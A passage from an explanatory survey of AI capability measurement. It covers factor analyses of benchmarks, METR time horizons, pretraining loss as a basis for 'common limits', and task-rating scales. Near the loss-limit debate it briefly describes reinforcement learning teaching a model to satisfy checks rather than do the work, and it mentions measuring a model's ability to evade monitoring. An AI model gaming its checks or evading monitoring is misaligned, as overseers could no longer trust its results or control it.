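Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They concluded that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and core language modelling, which is the ability to predict text. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models tended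 to score higher on both factors, with diminishing returns.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to models' test scores. This method finds the combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, while the second gave more weight to mathematics and code.

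The most extensive recent test, *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), concerns creativity. It ran 83 models on 67 sets of text-only tasks in six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language, and humour. One factor explained 81.5% of the variation across the six areas. This factor correlated with general knowledge and reasoning but was separable from both.

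Beaty and colleagues also found that telling a model to "be creative" improved its results far more than turning on its reasoning mode, which they take as evidence that the benchmark tests creativity in particular. Another explanation is that the instruction indicated what kind of answer would score well. The scoring of 24 benchmarks relied on AI judges. The researchers corrected for how strict each judge was, but this cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. If they all gave polished prose higher scores, a model that wrote it would do better in several areas at once.

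Across five tasks that both people and models attempted, the best person outscored the best model, but creativity was more general in models than in people. A person who writes good poetry may have had no practice at engineering, while most developers train their models on text about both.

### Why a strong factor leaves room for specialists

A factor that explains 81.5% of the variation still leaves room for individual strengths. It corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.8 between the areas. If scores follow a normal distribution and two areas correlate at 0.8, about one in five randomly chosen pairs of models will swap order between the two areas. Reversals are more common among models with similar total scores, which are often the ones a buyer is comparing.

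The figure also depends on which models are in the sample. Consider three old models and three new ones:

| Model | Coding | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Old 2 | 25% | 25% |
| Old 3 | 30% | 20% |
| New 1 | 80% | 90% |
| New 2 | 85% | 85% |
| New 3 | 90% | 80% |

Among the three new models, the best at coding is the worst at question answering, and the correlation between the two tests is −1. The same is true of the three old models. But across all six models the correlation is +0.96, and the first component accounts for 98% of the variation. That component mostly measures the difference between old and new models, so it is almost no help in choosing among the new ones.

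Real samples have some of this structure. Beaty and colleagues included models of widely varying sizes released between 2024 and 2026, and general progress over two years raises scores in every area. Their factor still reflects a real difference, since newer models are better at most things. However, an analysis of only the ten best models might find a weaker factor, and that analysis would be more relevant to choosing between them.

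The general factor also depends on which tests are included. If an analysis includes five tests of mathematics and one of vision, the factor will mostly reflect mathematics, and a model with poor vision can still score high on it. A weakness that every model shares, such as the lack of long-term memory storage in GPT-4 and GPT-5, has no effect on the factor. A population of models could therefore have a very strong general factor even if none of them could do half of what people do.

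A strong factor also has more than one possible cause. Larger models trained on more data may develop an ability that helps with every task, or a developer with a large budget may buy better training data for each domain separately. Both would produce the same correlations. Controlled training experiments can distinguish between them by changing what a model learns in one domain and measuring the effect on the others. The results so far suggest that both explanations are partly right.

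### Further dimensions

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025) found a second dimension, after the general factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Models high on this dimension tend to be good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. This fits the residuals that Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench, but the two analyses used overlapping data, so they do not independently confirm each other.

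The four-axis version of the ECI goes further by giving every model four abilities. It uses multidimensional item response theory, an extension of the method behind the single index. The expected score on a benchmark is

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a_1 × θ_1 + a_2 × θ_2 + a_3 × θ_3 + a_4 × θ_4 − d)

- θ_1 to θ_4 are the test-taker's four abilities.
- a_1 to a_4 are the benchmark's loadings, which show how much each ability counts on that benchmark.
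- d is the benchmark's difficulty.
- c is the score from blind guessing.
- σ is the logistic function, as in the single index.

Suppose only two abilities matter, knowledge and agentic skill, and guessing earns nothing. Model A has abilities of 2 and 0, and model B has 0.5 and 1.5. A question-answering test has a difficulty of 1 and loadings of 1 on knowledge and 0.1 on agentic skill, so A should score 73% and B 41%. A coding test with the same difficulty but loadings of 0.2 and 1 reverses the order, with 35% for A and 65% for B. If only one ability mattered, this reversal could not happen, because the more capable model would have the higher expected score on every test.

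The formula predicted withheld scores clearly better with four abilities than with one. But the data alone did not determine the four abilities. Only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. To get consistent results, the formula's creators had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists in every respect, and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. With three abilities instead of four, the runs disagreed again.

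The results are therefore good evidence that models differ in more than one way, but weaker evidence that they differ in exactly four. The fourth ability, performance on older question-answering tests, is especially doubtful as a separate skill. The tests that define it most clearly had no results for any model released after mid-2024, so they may group together partly because only older models were tested on them.

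### METR's judgment tasks

These analyses cannot reveal abilities that their tests leave out, and most benchmarks leave out tasks without a clear right answer. METR's recent evaluations of Anthropic's models suggest that this omission matters. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

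A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, showed a similar contrast. METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable results, based mainly on information from Anthropic and a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used tasks designed to test judgment to evaluate public models on abilities that matter for AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and anticipating how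 a model might pass without having the skill being tested, and no program can check either.

Still, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff, since no design met that standard.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a test of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), in September as one of five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). LMCA presents a short text that defends a position, and a critique of it. The topics include ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts have rated 951 such critiques for qualities such as clarity, correctness, and how strongly they attack the position (*A dataset of rated conceptual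 arguments*, 2026). A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how close its ratings are to the experts'.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) sets out the formula for the error on one critique. All ratings run from 0 to 1, and Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the human one. For critiques that the human rater found reasonably clear,

error = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

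Centrality is how important the attacked point is to the position, and dead weight is the share of the critique that is beside the point. "Single issue" records whether the critique sticks to one objection. Suppose an expert gives a critique 0.8 overall, 0.9 for centrality, 0.8 for strength and 0.9 for correctness. A model gives it 0.5 overall, 0.5 for strength and 0.7 for correctness, and agrees with the expert on everything else. The error is then 0.15 + 0.054 + 0.02, or about 0.22.

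A low error means that a model agrees with a particular human rater, not that it is right about philosophy. Cautious ratings can also make a model look better than it is. If experts' overall ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would be off by only 0.25 on average. Comparing the model with people is therefore more informative than looking at its error alone.

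*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* reports two other findings that bear on the general factor. Generally more capable models also do better on this dataset, even though philosophical judgment is hard to train for directly. But letting a model reason at length before answering usually did not help. Extended reasoning has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, so at least one of the main sources of recent progress seems to carry over poorly to philosophical judgment.

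### A lasting gap or a closing lag

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to check.

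Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such results undermine forecasts based on benchmarks. He compared projections of how long a task models can complete against data on the models' use inside OpenAI and Google, and found the projections 33 and 41 times too long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period from which to infer a lasting difference, but one would expect a widening gap if skills learned on checkable tasks transferred poorly to ordinary work.

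Todd replies that people who make this argument confuse being worse at something with failing to improve at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. On LMCA, models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. He expects further progress because the usual training methods still work when results are slower to check, and because models carry over some of what they learn from checkable tasks.

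Todd notes that spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026 and that books with substantial AI-written content account for about 10% of book revenue. Those figures measure adoption, which can rise because a product is cheap. He also cites a benchmark of research taste, which is more relevant. Models design experiments to improve an outcome, such as another model's performance on a specific task, and a model with better taste gets the same result with less computing power. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. But the test requires outcomes that can be measured quickly, so it is weaker evidence of how well models choose research directions that might take years to produce results.

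Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills. How far they fall behind depends on how much more slowly they improve. Suppose judgment today is where coding was two years ago. If both improve at the same rate, judgment will reach each level two years after coding does. If judgment improves at half coding's rate, it will be four years behind in four years' time, and the delay will keep growing.

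Both cases are consistent with a model moving from clearly below a threshold to borderline above it in a year. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to give the same judgment tasks to successive models and have people score the results without knowing which model produced them. Even then, the raters' standards could change, and establishing a steady trend would take several releases. METR's Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

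## Human working time and text-prediction loss as common units

METR describes a model by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, because people already understand an hour of work. A point on the ECI, by contrast, has no meaning outside the index. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI prefers pretraining loss, which developers can calculate without giving the model any tasks. Both proposals replace percentages with a unit that stays the same when benchmarks change.

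### How METR times people

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier or debugging a complex system.

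METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there are typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes. A fourth person who gives up after four hours does not affect the result. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

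The people METR hires have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code would probably be faster. The calculation does not include the time the AI takes. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour.

### From successes and failures to a time horizon

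METR runs a model six times on each task and records every run as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- α reflects the model's overall ability.
- β shows how much harder tasks become for the model each time their length doubles.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight hours to sixteen.

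Suppose a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so they fall by a factor of 16. Eight hours is half an hour doubled four times, and halving the odds at each doubling gives exactly that factor. The slope β is therefore the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, and the curve predicts these success rates:

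| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The model's 50% time horizon is two hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Its 99% horizon would be 73 seconds, since a 99% success rate requires odds of success of 99 to 1. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

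Real data contain tasks of many lengths, and no curve passes through every success rate, so the fitting procedure chooses the α and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first version of the test. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

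### The figures and the 16-hour ceiling

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of those estimates and two later ones. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May METR announced the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
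|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so the January figures are no longer exact, but the correction is small compared with the width of the intervals.

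The intervals grow because the strongest models solve most of the available tasks. METR therefore has little data near the task length where the curve crosses 50%, so small changes in the results move the crossing point a long way. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its page, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The top of that model's interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers nearly eleven months of progress.

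When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 a month later, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so.

METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues also include an appendix on a new way of modelling capability, which they call MCI. In their title, they describe the relevant abilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

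### Human time and difficulty for a model

Time would be an ideal unit if every extra hour of human work made a task harder for a model in a regular way. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of time in the formula with a flexible curve f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

The function f, fitted to the data, converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is therefore, on average, hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

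Horizon estimates for early models are unstable because they fall in the flat region, where difficulty barely changes with task length. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Both values lie in that region, so a small difference in success rates could account for the drop.

Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty, based partly on how long the task takes humans and partly on other features. On withheld data, their methods predicted success better than METR's. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their results mainly change what a given increase in horizon means.

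Longer tasks can also be harder for reasons unrelated to their length. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be simple, like web searches, while the long ones often require specialist knowledge of machine learning. A model that learns more about machine learning could therefore gain a longer horizon without getting better at sustaining work on a long project. To separate these abilities, METR would need short tasks that require expert knowledge and long ones that don't.

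Hours are also not interchangeable between subjects. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A two-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of whether a model could do a film-editing task that takes a person two hours. Even within software, METR's agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

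### How a few long tasks affect the trend

In 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly one to four hours. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks at the time fell within that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those six were probably cybersecurity contests, so the low figure may partly reflect how Anthropic handled a sensitive subject.

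The earlier example shows how sensitive the horizon can be to a few results on long tasks. If the test has 15 eight-hour tasks and the model solves three of them, its success rate on those tasks is 20% and its horizon is two hours. If it solves five, the rate is 33% and the same calculation gives a horizon of about 3.2 hours, an increase of 59%. The 80% horizon stays at 30 minutes because the results on short tasks have not changed.

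Descriptions of many tasks are public, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine learning, the subjects of most of the relevant tasks. The post does not claim that they train on such tasks to improve their position on METR's chart.

The post also argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees exponential growth. Its author recovered the trend from each model's average score, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. A METR employee replied that other curves give an exponential trend too. The employee thinks the trend arises because the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' average scores rise at a fairly steady rate.

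That reply answers the objection to the curve but leaves open how impressive the trend is. A commenter on the post noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on average, GPT-5 scored 70% and o3 scored 66%. On METR's scale, Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. Progress over the same year would look much smaller on a chart of average scores. Hours are the better scale for someone who wants to give models longer projects, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

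New tasks can change the trend even when the models stay the same. For its January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Estimates for old models mostly fell and those for recent models rose, which made progress look faster:

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
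| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row shows no change partly because METR reused its old estimates for models before 2023. The 20-day difference in the last row is substantial, because horizons that double every 109 days grow about tenfold in a year, while those that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It also moved the tests to different software, but a comparison of the two systems suggested that this had little effect. For the period since 2023, the uncertainty intervals of the two doubling times overlap.

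The revision increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of these 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Paying several experts to spend days on each long task is expensive, and the expense grows as models improve.

Errors in human times affect individual horizons much more than the doubling time. Multiplying every human time by 1.5 would multiply every horizon by 1.5 and leave the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several kinds of error and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

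An error that affects only long tasks would change the estimated doubling time. Suppose horizons rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If the tasks listed at 16 hours really take 8, there were only three doublings, each lasting more than five months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would cause this kind of error.

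Other organisations' measurements could reveal errors of this kind, but there are few to compare. In Costa's audit, METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results about AI progress (73%), a concentration equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. None of the 35 open-weight models in the audit had a METR horizon, and only seven of the 62 systems had both a horizon and a public estimate of training compute. Costa does not blame METR, whose documentation made much of the audit possible. But METR's results are not independent confirmations of one another, because they share tasks and methods and can therefore share the same errors.

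### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining loss avoids the problem of choosing and timing tasks. It measures how much probability a model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(x_i), where the sum runs over all N tokens

Here P(x_i) is the probability the model assigned to token x_i given the tokens before it. Suppose the next four tokens in a program had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average to a loss of 1.15. Perplexity, e^L, restates the loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, in this case about 3.2.

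A model needs more than good grammar to reach low loss. To predict the last line of a calculation, it has to give high probability to the right answer, and knowing what a program does helps it predict the program's next line. Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted performance on 12 datasets regardless of model size or the amount of training data. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks.

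In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured them all on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

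A sevenfold acceleration in the fall in loss does not necessarily mean a sevenfold acceleration in ability. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is arbitrary, such as the name a programmer gives a variable. Loss therefore has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.90 to 0.87 removes 10% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.6, but 30% if the floor is 0.8.

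Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In less than that time, the ECI rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. Most of the progress users noticed in those years must have come from later stages of training and from letting models reason before answering. Loss began to improve markedly again with GPT-5.3.

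Some of the curve's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of text to test on. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If one tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and another into 900, a total loss of 1,000 averages 1.00 per token with the first and 1.11 with the second. It is unclear whether the published curve corrects for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

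### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki published these figures even though they could help OpenAI's competitors, because he wants developers to agree on when to slow down. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

Loss is practical for this purpose because it doesn't depend on a harness or a judge and can keep falling after models have reached the top of a benchmark. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in the algorithms used to train AI could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work. Anyone who expects this has good reason to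 want a warning measure that will still work then.

A limit on loss would also cover gains from better algorithms, because it would apply however a company reached that loss. Under a limit on computing power, a company that found an algorithm to train the same model with half the computing power could train a stronger model without exceeding the limit.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss is hard to compare across companies, is not tied to tests that could guide decisions, leaves out advances made after pretraining, and has an unknown minimum. This second problem is serious for a regulator, who cannot tell from a loss of 0.85 whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

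### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 and published his own company's loss curve. Each company measures loss with its own code, so readers can compare the curves' slopes but not their levels. Even the slopes depend partly on the test material. If every model already predicts half of the tokens perfectly, the average loss falls only half as fast as the loss on the remaining tokens.

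Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it doesn't register the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists his examples, which use a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
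| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, but their losses differ by only 0.002. Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 and would reach a limit on loss sooner, although o3 scores 12 points higher. These examples show that a limit on loss would not have stopped a large increase in capability, but they can't show how often loss ranks models in the wrong order, because Kaplan presumably chose them to make his point.

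Kaplan also objects that developers could change the loss without changing what the model can do. According to oaoage, he mentions both how a company organises its training and the format of the evaluation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the crude example of a very capable model that works without ever using the letter Z. If it gave that letter a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite.

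Auditors would notice that trick, but a small distortion would be harder to spot. Suppose a developer makes its model reserve 2% of the probability in every prediction for a token that never occurs. The probability of each real token falls by 2%, and the loss rises by about 0.02 if measured with natural logarithms. The model still ranks the real tokens in the same order, so it is just as useful. A rise of 0.02 would hide about eleven months of progress on OpenAI's curve before 2026, but only about seven weeks at the later pace.

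Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could read the training code and data and briefly retrain a model to bring out any hidden ability. They admit that the line between gaming and legitimate research may be unclear. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also affect its loss.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would give developers an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to satisfy whatever checks its work instead of doing the work properly. Developers could also use the delay to find better training methods, which would allow a sudden jump in capability if they later lifted or broke the limit.

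Larsen and colleagues share the worry about unused methods and think later training alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal because a limit would gain time and developers could add other restrictions. They also think an outside organisation could fairly easily create a shared test text, which would make companies' losses more comparable.

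The two chief scientists disagree less than the exchange might suggest, since Pachocki would also base his limits on "other measurements". Kaplan wants to measure overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the last of these. Kaplan also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Loss could then give an early warning during training, before a model is ready for other tests, and the other measures would cover what the model learns later.

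### How far the measures agree

Ho and colleagues found that the ECI and the time horizon agree well about which models are more capable. If they had disagreed, at least one of them would be a poor measure of general ability. The ECI predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, a correlation of about 0.92. The logarithm is the natural choice because the ECI has risen roughly linearly while horizons have grown exponentially.

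The two measures also have different weaknesses, since the horizon depends on METR's human timings and the ECI depends on its mix of benchmarks. A problem with one would not affect the other, so their agreement is evidence that the general rise in both is not just a product of either method.

An R² of 0.85 still allows large differences between individual models. If the horizons in a sample have a standard deviation of 2.5 doublings, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 × √0.15, or about one doubling. A model with a predicted horizon of four hours could easily have an actual horizon of two or eight hours, and buyers often care about differences of that size.

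Part of the correlation arises because newer models do better on both measures. If release date explained 92% of the variation in each measure, and the remaining variation in one were unrelated to that in the other, their correlation would be 0.92 and their R² about 0.85, the same as the real result. In that case, knowing that a model scored unusually high for its release date on one measure would not help predict its score on the other. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a more demanding test.

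The measures also draw on similar tasks. The ECI includes coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, and METR's tasks are mostly software work. Training a model heavily on programming will improve both numbers, even if the model gets no better at law or history. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledges that the three measures that showed an acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have deliberately sought improvement. Their agreement is good evidence of faster progress in those subjects but much weaker evidence for work that is harder to check.

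Pretraining loss is less closely tied to these tasks, so agreement with it would be more informative. But in Kaplan's four OpenAI examples, the correlation between loss and capability, as measured by AECI, is close to zero. Four models chosen to illustrate a disagreement can't establish the general relationship, and Du's results show that loss is a good predictor of performance before later training changes the model. Comparing loss with benchmark results immediately after pretraining, and again after reinforcement learning, would show how much of the disagreement each stage creates.

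## Describing a model before a deployment decision

The ECI, the time horizon and pretraining loss describe a model in general terms, but people deciding whether to use a model need to know how well it will do a particular job. Suppose a hospital is considering a coding agent, an AI system that programs with little supervision, to maintain the software that carries laboratory results and drug orders between departments. The hospital needs to know whether this version of the model, with these tools and permissions, will do this work reliably, not how close it is to AGI. A general index can help with a shortlist, since a model that is far behind on everything is unlikely to be good at this job. But two models with the same ECI could differ greatly in how often they corrupt a patient's record.

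Before releasing a model, developers have to judge whether it stays below the danger thresholds they have set, which is a similarly narrow question.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Describing a job and a model on the same scales is one way to connect tests to that job. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with written criteria for 18 scales. Most cover a kind of reasoning or knowledge, and a few cover other things that make a task hard, such as its length or how unusual it is. A task that makes no demand of a given kind rates 0 on that scale, and the hardest tasks rate 5 or more. The researchers had GPT-4o apply the criteria to 16,108 items from 63 tasks. A question about converting a child's dose from milligrams to millilitres might rate 2 for quantitative reasoning, 2 for scientific knowledge and 0 for understanding other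 people's intentions.

They then plotted how often each of 15 language models succeeded at each level of demand. Success rates generally fall as demand rises. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a task demands level 3 in both quantitative reasoning and scientific knowledge, a model with an ability of 4 in the first and 2 in the second can probably manage the arithmetic but will probably lack the knowledge.

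Zhou and colleagues predicted a model's success on individual items with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learns from one model's past results which combinations of demands that model can meet. Its only input is the ratings, so evaluators can apply it to any task they can rate, even one that no model has attempted. It predicted the results of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B correctly about 88% of the time. It also outperformed predictors that used the text of the items, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks.

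How good 88% prediction accuracy is depends on how often the model succeeds. If a model solves 75% of the items, someone who always predicts success will be right 75% of the time. Raising accuracy from 75% to 88% removes about half the errors, which is useful, but roughly one prediction in eight is still wrong.

The ratings also show what a benchmark actually tests. Zhou and colleagues found that questions from a civil service exam, meant to test logical reasoning, also required a lot of specialised knowledge. TimeQA, which tests reasoning about dates, had mostly medium-difficulty questions. The hospital could rate a sample of its own past repairs in the same way. If its work on drug orders often requires level 4 knowledge and a benchmark rarely goes above level 3, a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would do that work.

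The published accuracy applies to language models answering questions. An agent that edits files for an hour can fail in ways that none of the 18 scales cover, such as running a correct command on the wrong database. A language model rated the tasks, and although Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with people's, if it misrates an unfamiliar kind of task, the resulting prediction will be confident but wrong.

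### Choosing test items one at a time

Zhou and colleagues' predictor needs a model's results on a large set of items before it can learn anything about that model. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) reduced the number to 16 by using adaptive testing, in which each answer determines the next question. The test can then skip questions that would reveal little, such as 7 × 8 for a pupil who has just solved a quadratic equation.

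The method first needs a large record of how other models have done. Krumdick and colleagues collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials they used 55 of the models to estimate the properties of the items and kept the other ten for testing. Their formula is a variant of the one behind the four-axis ECI:

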